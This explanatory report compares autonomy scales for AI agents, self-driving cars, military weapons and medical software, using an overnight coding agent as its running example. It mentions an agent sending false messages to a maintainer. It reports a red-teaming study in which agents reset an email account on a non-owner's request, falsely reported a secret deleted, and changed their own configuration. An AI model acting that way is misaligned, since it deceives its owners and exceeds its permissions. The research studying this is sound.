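The agent's reason for sending the false messages made no difference to the maintainer who received them, but it matters for preventing the next case. If agents do harm only in pursuit of assigned goals, giving them solvable tasks, clear limits and credit for admitting failure should remove much of the conflict. But an agent with a goal of its own would still have a reason to compete after its operators had corrected these problems in every task.

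## General scales of autonomy and where they fail

People who deploy an AI agent have to decide how much it may do alone, whether or not it has goals of its own. They often express this decision as a number, such as "level 4 autonomy". The number means little without the name of the scale, because researchers have published several general scales that rank different things.

One agent can get a different rating on almost every general scale of autonomy. Suppose an online shop starts charging some customers twice late one night. A coding agent that monitors the shop's software reads the error logs, finds the fault, writes a fix in a separate copy of the program and runs the tests. The fix is ready by three in the morning, but the agent waits for an engineer to approve it at eight before releasing it.

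### From ten levels to four functions

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents that companies build for their own use, traces today's scales back to this one. Later authors usually word its ten levels roughly as follows:

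1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
6. It gives a person limited time to object before it acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

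Releasing the fix is at level 5. But the agent wrote and tested the fix without asking anyone and reported it afterwards, which is level 7, so a single number can't describe both. The scale also changes what it measures, from how far the computer narrows the options at the lower levels to how much it tells people at the upper ones.

Sheridan helped revise the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), written with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The paper divides a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The overnight agent is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, and also in acting, because it performs the release itself. It is moderately automated in deciding, because it chooses a fix but the engineer makes the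 final decision.

The three researchers wanted designers to choose these levels first by their effects on people, such as workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. For risky decisions, this often means automating the first two functions much more than the third.

### Scales made for AI agents

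Most scales for AI agents have returned to a single number. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks the AI's role on six levels, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) A consultant does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it. An expert drives the work while a person gives guidance and feedback.

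The overnight agent seems to be an expert (level 4), but it could also be a consultant (level 2). Morris and colleagues list programming with a code-generating model under consultant, and an engineer who starts the agent by hand each night is arguably only consulting it.

They also criticise the older scales for measuring how much control designers give up to the computer. They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that a system can be highly automated and still leave people with a lot of control. A camera, for example, can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph. In their view, more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still prefer a lower one. A driving examiner will still need a car that the candidate has to drive, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere.

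*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. Its scale runs from no autonomy (A.0) through one automated task (A.1) to all tasks without oversight (A.5). At A.3, a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. This describes the overnight agent well, although "most tasks" depends on how one counts. The agent does two of three tasks alone if the tasks are investigating, fixing and releasing, and all but one of hundreds if every file it reads counts as a task.

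An autonomy rating also depends on what counts as part of the job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, at A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, even though nobody helps it choose a move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools is also at A.3, though it can do far more in the world. To distinguish such systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add ratings for goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 for efficacy, and Claude scores 3.

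Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank the user's role instead. At the shop, their five levels would look like this:

| Level | The engineer's role | How the repair would go |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | She plans the investigation and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
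| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for her expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | She can read its logs and switch it off, but has no other way to step in |

The overnight agent is at L4, where Feng and colleagues also placed the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent in June 2025. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, software and request to show that a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its ability.

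*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) ranks systems by how independently they can make decisions when working with a human teammate. At L2, a system handles well-defined parts of a job alone. At L3, it must also decide when to hand control back, as when a surgical robot stitching a wound calls a surgeon because of unexpected bleeding. At L4, it works alone continuously within set limits, but people can override it. The overnight agent is at L2 if it waits only because a rule requires it to.

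### Two numbers instead of one

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system one level for what it can do and another for what it may do. They developed the method at the oil company ExxonMobil, and it works roughly like this:

1. Reviewers rate the system's capability from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a "plant manager" that can run a whole operation.
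2. The capability rating sets a ceiling on allowed autonomy, so a C4 system can have at most A4.
3. Reviewers decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level.
4. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, where a person starts every task, the company redesigns the system.

At A2, a system only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, with approval or some way to undo or limit the damage. At A4, people set goals and limits beforehand but don't approve each action, and at A5 they set only policies.

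The overnight agent would be at C4 and A3. ExxonMobil gives the same ratings to a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Each of the system's agents is only at C3, but together they detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair, which makes the whole system C4. Another system, which helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year, is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down an oil well.

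The ceiling works badly for simple machines. A thermostat would be at C1 at best, so it could run only when someone called on it, even though it can safely heat a building all winter. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their ceiling allows little of that freedom. They also haven't yet studied how consistently different reviewers assign the levels.

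### Why the ratings differ

The overnight agent's ratings are:

| Scale | What it ranks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and what people hear about it | 5 for the release, 7 for the rest |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Automation of four functions | High, high, medium, high |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4, or possibly 2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The share of tasks done without a person | A.3 |
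| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4 |
| Mirsky | Decisions independent of a teammate | L2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission | C4 and A3 |

Lassiter and Bent distinguish scales based on the agent's performance of tasks, the agent's role and the user's role. Changing one thing about the overnight agent at a time shows how much this matters:

| Change | Rating that moves | Rating that stays |
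|---|---|---|
| The shop installs a better model but keeps its rules | Capability may rise from C4 to C5 | Allowed autonomy, A3 |
| The agent releases fixes itself and reports in the morning | Allowed autonomy rises from A3 to A4 | Capability, C4 |
| The agent asks which of two fixes the shop prefers | The user's role changes from approver (L4) to consultant (L3) | Allowed autonomy, A3 |
| The agent recognises a fault beyond its ability and wakes the engineer | Mirsky's level rises from L2 to L3 | The user's role, L4 |

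The last two changes both make the agent consult the engineer more, but one lowers its level and the other raises it. The top levels also conflict. Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 system to know when to consult people, whereas Feng and colleagues' L5 agent gives people no way to contribute. A law banning "level 5 agents" would therefore ban different things depending on the scale.

### Autonomy certificates

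Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels to certify agents. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, available software and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's software or surroundings changed.

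Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might hardly communicate and would be hard to steer.

Feng and colleagues propose to find an agent's level by testing how much help it needs. Suppose the standard is to fix 80 of 100 faults. The overnight agent fixes 62 alone and 84 when an engineer approves or rejects its proposals, so it is at L4. A newer model fixes 85 alone, so the test puts it at L5. But they define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The shop still requires approval for every release, so by that definition the agent is no more autonomous than before. The certifying body would have to check separately that the agent cannot get around the approval rule.

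A lower level of autonomy may also add little safety. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money on its own as soon as a user clicks "approve" carries much the same risk as one that needs no click.

### The older criticism

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed many of the studies of autonomy levels that the department had funded and concluded that they were not particularly helpful for designing systems.

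The board objected that levels draw attention to the computer, when success depends on how well the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle has one fixed degree of autonomy for a whole mission, but an aircraft may operate at several levels at once, holding its course without help while a person controls its camera. The board added that treating levels as steps in a development plan gives a poor return on investment, because a useful capability usually requires a combination of functions.

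It recommended that the department drop the debate about levels of autonomy. Designers should instead decide explicitly which functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer, let that division change with the mission phase and the level of command, and make the trade-offs visible.

The overnight agent illustrates the board's point about operators. The engineer may catch a mistake if she sees the changed lines, the test results and a list of what the agent could not check, but her approval is almost worthless if all she sees at eight o'clock is a green tick. She is an approver at L4 either way, so the level leaves out what she is shown, which may be the most important design decision.

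A year later Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson took the criticism further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They rejected these beliefs:

1. **Autonomy has one dimension.** It has at least two: how well a machine can manage without help, and how free it is from outside control.
2. **Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development plans.** What a machine can do alone depends on the task and the situation, so no fixed order of levels holds everywhere.
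3. **Autonomy is a component.** Engineers cannot simply add it to a machine, because it depends on how the machine's abilities fit its work.
4. **Autonomous systems are autonomous.** No machine, and no person, can do every task in every situation without help.
5. **Full autonomy removes the need to collaborate.** More capable machines take on more demanding work, which still has to fit in with what people are doing.
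6. **Machines simply replace or multiply human effort.** They change the work, and give people new jobs such as monitoring.
7. **Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.** It is neither.

Some newer methods address part of this problem. Zheng and colleagues' two ratings roughly match the two dimensions in the first point, and NIST's ALFUS framework had already separated a system's independence from the difficulty of its mission and surroundings. Feng and colleagues list the controls people need at each level, which takes the operator into account. But they still assign one level to the whole agent, even though the overnight agent needs approval for only one part of its work.

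### A test with real agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-wrote, used Mirsky's scale to describe working agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to make them fail. The agents could edit their own instructions and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a command line.

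The study puts the agents at L2, because they could send email and manage files but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. Yet they took actions suited to L4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete a secret. The agent had no function for deleting an email, so it reset its whole email account and reported that the secret was gone, although the data could still be recovered. A system at L3 would have stopped and asked its owner.

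Other behaviour points to other levels. The agents answered routine emails and referred suspicious ones to their owners, which resembles L3. But they rarely started work unprompted, even though the software woke them every half hour to check for things to do. That feature often failed during the study, which may explain some of their passivity, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after repairing it.

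The critics were therefore right that one agent can be at several levels at once. An agent's rating also depends heavily on the choice of scale. Zheng and colleagues mention that some people might place OpenClaw near C5, the top of their capability scale, because they rate planning and software use. Shapira and colleagues put the agents near the bottom of Mirsky's scale because they looked at whether the agents knew their own limits. A company that relied on the C5 rating would have no ceiling on allowed autonomy and could find the problem only through its risk review.

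The agents would also be hard to certify. Feng and colleagues propose renewing an agent's certificate when its software changes, but these agents could install new software within minutes of passing the test.

Still, the scale helped the researchers state the danger briefly: agents with an L2 grasp of their situation were taking L4 actions. A single overall rating would have hidden this mismatch, which they found by comparing two ratings on the same scale. The L2 rating is their judgement, not a measurement. Because they were looking for failures, the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

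### What a single scale is still good for

The Defense Science Board's criticism was about design, and a scale that doesn't help engineers build a system can still help other people review it. Zheng and colleagues limit their scale to five levels because lawyers and risk managers have to use it as well as engineers, and warn that people may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels to decide how closely a company should govern each agent. A rough order is enough for that purpose if everyone uses the same scale.

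A scale can also track one system over time. If the shop moves its engineer from approver to observer, the new level reflects the engineer's loss of control, even though the software and the work stay the same. The shop could require a fresh review before making that change.

Autonomy levels are much less reliable for comparing different systems or for telling an engineer what an agent may do. A shop, for example, would do better to write that its agent may change and test the payment code on its own but needs approval to release it. That sentence gives the task, the function and the limit, which "level 4" leaves out.

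## Autonomy categories for vehicles and weapons

A level of autonomy is easier to use when it specifies a task and the conditions in which it applies. The best-known scale of this kind is for cars, which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published in 2014 and revised in 2021. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels for AI agents from this scale.

### The six driving levels

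The SAE standard, J3016, divides driving into three jobs and assigns each one to the driver or the system:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Shared | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road | System | System |

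A Level 1 system steers or controls the speed, but not both. A Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. At Level 3 drivers may look away but have to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, so the car can drive with no one in it. A Level 5 car, which no company sells, would do the same anywhere a person could drive.

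When a Level 4 car can't continue its journey, it only has to bring itself to a safe stop. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many of them sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they should go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. They were still Level 4 vehicles, but they didn't meet NIST's definition of full autonomy, or Goncharuk's stricter one, because they couldn't complete their trips without help.

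### Where a level applies

A level applies to one feature of a car within its operational design domain, the conditions in which that feature is designed to work. The same car might offer Level 3 in slow motorway traffic and only Level 2 elsewhere. Unless the conditions are stated, "Level 4" could describe a shuttle that drives slowly along a single street or a taxi that covers a whole city at night.

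Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 inside the areas it serves. In a city that Waymo doesn't serve, the same car would have to stay parked or have a person at the wheel. Waymo therefore grows by adding territory. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the new total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five of its regions, to open within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

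Waymo's driverless service is no longer a trial. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports the figure from the state regulator's data.

### Whether the cars are safer than people

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published one of the most detailed comparisons with human drivers in 2025, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The method was roughly this:

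1. Count Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator.
2. Work out how often human drivers crash on ordinary streets in the same counties, from police records and estimates of miles driven.
3. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile.
4. Raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report all of them to the police.
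5. Compare the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but that figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

These differences are too large for the fourth step to explain, and the method is much fairer than comparing Waymo with a national average. But Waymo's own staff made the comparison, and their benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so a sober person in a new car would come closer to Waymo's record. Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there are no occupants to injure on those miles.

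The comparison covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. Waymo also drove these miles before it offered the public rides on motorways and before it entered most of its present cities. The result is evidence about one company's cars in particular conditions, and a regulator could learn little from it about another company's Level 4 system.

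### What the levels leave out

An SAE level describes how the manufacturer designed the driving to be shared between the driver and the car, not how well the car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle the steering, braking and lane changes for a whole trip, but it is at Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it. A slow shuttle that runs along a single street can be at Level 4. People who read the levels as a ranking of ability will expect the Tesla to have the higher level, and a driver who makes this mistake may stop watching the road.

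A more serious problem with Level 3 is that the driver can turn her attention to something else but may have to take over at short notice. Under the international regulation on automated lane keeping, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the regulation's top speed, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. The driver has to put down her phone, work out what is happening and decide what to do, and the request is most likely to come when the road has become difficult. A driver who rarely has to take over also gets less practice at it.

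Engineers can reduce the danger by giving the driver more warning before she must take over, or by making the car better at stopping safely without her. Better automatic stopping moves a Level 3 car towards Level 4, and some manufacturers have argued for skipping Level 3. Despite its higher number, a Level 3 car can be harder to use safely than a good Level 2 car that never lets the driver look away.

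### Britain's legal alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sorts cars by whether someone has to monitor the car or its surroundings so as to step in immediately, rather than by SAE level. If so, that person is legally the driver, however capable the software. The government may authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without such monitoring. To count as safe, it must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

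The Act then distinguishes cars that need a "user-in-charge", a person who is not driving but is in a position to take the controls, from cars that don't. If a car doesn't need one, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

Suppose a woman reads a novel while her authorised car drives her along a motorway, and the car breaks the speed limit. She has not committed the offence, and the regulator would hold the company that obtained the authorisation responsible. If the car asks her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again when she takes the controls or when the allotted time runs out. Throughout the journey she has to be fit to drive, so she can't be drunk, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

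This establishes whom to prosecute, which the SAE levels do not. It also removes the temptation to treat a very good Level 2 system as nearly self-driving, and the Act restricts marketing that could confuse people about the difference. The handover problem remains, since a user-in-charge may still have to take over driving on request. But the Act expects an authorised car to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, so her inattention should not by itself cause a crash. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to test these rules.

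### Who selects the target

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," sorts weapons by who chooses their targets. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A missile homes in on an aircraft that a pilot has chosen |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles as a sailor watches |
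| Autonomous | The weapon | A drone searches an area and attacks what it recognises as a target |

Formally, the second category is a subset of the third. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force with all of these weapons, but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, while semi-autonomous ones generally don't, so contractors have good reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label.

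The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements and doesn't prohibit developing any particular weapon.

### Borderline weapons

In the semi-autonomous category, an operator may select either an individual target or a "specific target group." Several of the hard cases depend on how specific the group has to be, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* analyzes some of them.

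The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies over an area, detects enemy radar signals and dives onto their source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but the drone finds the particular radar. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the directive. The directive's examples of a target group that an operator has selected are a particular flight of aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. "Enemy radars in this valley" could also be read as such a group, but it fits the examples less well, because someone who launches a Harpy may not know whether there is a radar in the valley.

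In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. They did far more on their own than a Harpy does, but they were only semi-autonomous because operators had picked the final target groups on their screens.

The Turkish Kargu-2 is harder to place because the facts are in dispute. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between the operator and the drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, rejects this and says a human operator carries out precision strikes. The missing data link doesn't prove autonomy, since many guided missiles also fly without one after a person has chosen the target.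 The classification depends on whether a person or the drone chose the targets in Libya, which nobody has publicly established.

A target group can also scatter during an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, the weapon may have changed from semi-autonomous at launch to autonomous on arrival. The commander's approval of the attack may then not cover what the drones do next.

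Writers even disagree about whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), maintains that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Yet it later warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The paper's two claims are consistent only if "end-to-end" is the stricter standard. CSIS uses the term for a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and decides how to strike. The directive requires much less, so a drone could meet its standard without meeting CSIS's.

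### One drone in three categories

The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission, according to Just Security. They would be autonomous weapons if they did this without human supervision. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would make them semi-autonomous.

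An army could move such a drone from one category to another by changing its orders, without modifying its software. Just Security concludes that a weapon is fully autonomous if it is both able and authorised to select targets. The directive is less clear. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and a drone under strict orders may still be able to do so. If "can" refers only to ability, the Altius is always autonomous. If it also includes permission, the drone's category depends on current rules, which commanders would have a strong reason to relax if an enemy jammed the radio link.

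### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she lists do not include a new directive. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried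 by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

CSIS wants the revision to cover software as well as drones. A program might combine feeds from hundreds of sensors, pick a target and send the nearest drone to attack it. Anyone who looks only at the drone may miss that the program chose the target. Since the directive's test concerns target selection, it makes sense to apply it to whatever selects the target. But CSIS would also include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and a category that broad would no longer single out target selection, the decision that makes autonomous weapons controversial.

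### The dispute with Anthropic

The same definitions mattered in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, but denied planning either use.

The two positions were further apart than that denial suggests. Because the directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, "any lawful purpose" could include their use. The Pentagon also wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so a company that wants a lasting limit has reason to put it in a contract. The Pentagon had reason not to let a supplier decide how it may fight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued more narrowly that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, a claim that testing could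 in principle confirm or refute.

Puresource News reports that the government then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and called the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. The outlet also reports that the National Security Agency received a waiver to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

The contract dispute did not settle what "fully autonomous" covers when a language model is involved. Claude would be an unlikely choice to steer a drone, but it could rank possible targets for an officer to approve. The officer would formally select the targets, but if she approves a hundred an hour from the model's list, she may exercise very little judgment of her own.

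### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to consider the treaty expert group's report, which set out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

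The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. It decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports, and left open whether the accord would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

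Just Security blames much of the earlier lack of progress on disagreement over definitions. That disagreement explains at most part of what happened in November. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets using sensors instead of human input, which is close to the Pentagon's definition. Both sides could probably agree that the Harpy qualifies and still disagree about whether to ban it.

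### Conditions of use or a single decision

Human supervision can change a weapon's autonomy category but not a car's SAE level. A prototype Level 4 car is still Level 4 when a company tests it with a safety driver aboard, because the level reflects what the engineers designed the car to do. An autonomous drone, however, can become semi-autonomous if an army requires an operator to approve every target. A car's level therefore may not show how much supervision it currently gets, and a weapon's category may not show how much it could do with less supervision.

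The weapon categories also don't account for where a weapon is used. A Harpy over an empty desert and a Harpy near a civilian airport are in the same category, although the second is far more likely to hit the wrong radar. The directive addresses this separately by requiring tests of whether a weapon completes its attack within the time and area its operators intended, and breaks off or asks for instructions if it can't. These limits work rather like an operational design domain, but the label "autonomous" doesn't indicate what they are.

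Fallback is simpler for cars, because stopping is usually safe. Breaking off an attack may be just as safe for a drone hunting tanks, but a ship's gun that stops firing could let a missile through. The weapons scheme is instead based on the decision that people most want a human to make, and driving has no such decision. If SAE sorted cars by who chooses the destination, a Waymo taxi would be in the same category as a 1950s car, since a person chooses in both.

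## Autonomy categories for medicine and AI research

### Who interprets the result

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services. An appendix to the codes sorts medical software by what it produces and how doctors use it. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the association revised in May 2026, has three classes:

- **Assistive** software picks out clinically relevant data. A doctor has to interpret the data and write the report.
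- **Augmentative** software turns the data into a new measure, such as an index or a risk score, but draws no conclusion from it.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

The line between assistive and augmentative programs is thin. An assistive program may describe a scan as "suggestive of" a disease, but a program that gives it a risk score is augmentative. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, companies applying for codes especially wanted this boundary clarified. The number of codes classified this way has grown from one in 2021 to 43.

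The autonomous class has three levels of its own:

| Level | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| II | Prepares to act on its conclusion | Has a reasonable chance to stop the action beforehand |
| III | Acts on its conclusion | Reviews its performance over time and intervenes if necessary |

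Software can therefore be "autonomous" even if it only reaches a conclusion. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a Level I program would be at about level 4, where the computer suggests one option.

The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gives retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices anything wrong, and can cause blindness. A staff member photographs the retina, and software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. No doctor interprets the photographs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018, after a trial with 900 diabetic patients. The system correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

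This fits Level I best, because someone still has to act on the recommendation to refer the patient. A specialist will discover the error if the software wrongly refers a healthy patient, but if it misses the disease, as it did in about one case in eight, nobody may look at the patient's eyes again until the next screening.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further and agreed to let AI programs prescribe. The state can waive laws for companies that test promising technology, including the law that only licensed professionals may prescribe. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with a company called Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

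1. The patient confirms her identity on a website.
2. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription.
3. It asks about her medicines and medical history.
4. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to one of the company's doctors.

Doctors were to review the renewals of the first 250 patients before they went out, and to check fewer as the pilot progressed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its first phase after seven months, with doctors reviewing the AI's work.

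The results from the first five months look good, but the way they were checked has weaknesses. The AI recommended renewing 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, which brought the total approved by either doctor to 97%. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it hadn't asked about. Utah has begun an independent review.

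Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board, told AP that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news, and the board asked the state to halt it. The AI may also make too many referrals, since doctors considered 31% of them unnecessary. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would make it more useful but would also remove doctors from some of the cases they now see.

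A second pilot covers new prescriptions. Nolla Health began offering them in October 2026, for eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The patient scans her face with an app, which scores the acne, weighs the score against her medical history and chooses a treatment. Doctors check the prescriptions in three stages, which correspond roughly to the AMA's levels:

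| Patients | When a doctor checks | Closest AMA level |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before each prescription goes out | I |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out | III |
| All later patients | Monthly, at least 10% of prescriptions | III |

The pilot skips Level II, because once the app starts sending prescriptions itself, no doctor gets an alert and a chance to stop the prescription. This switch can happen without any change to the software.

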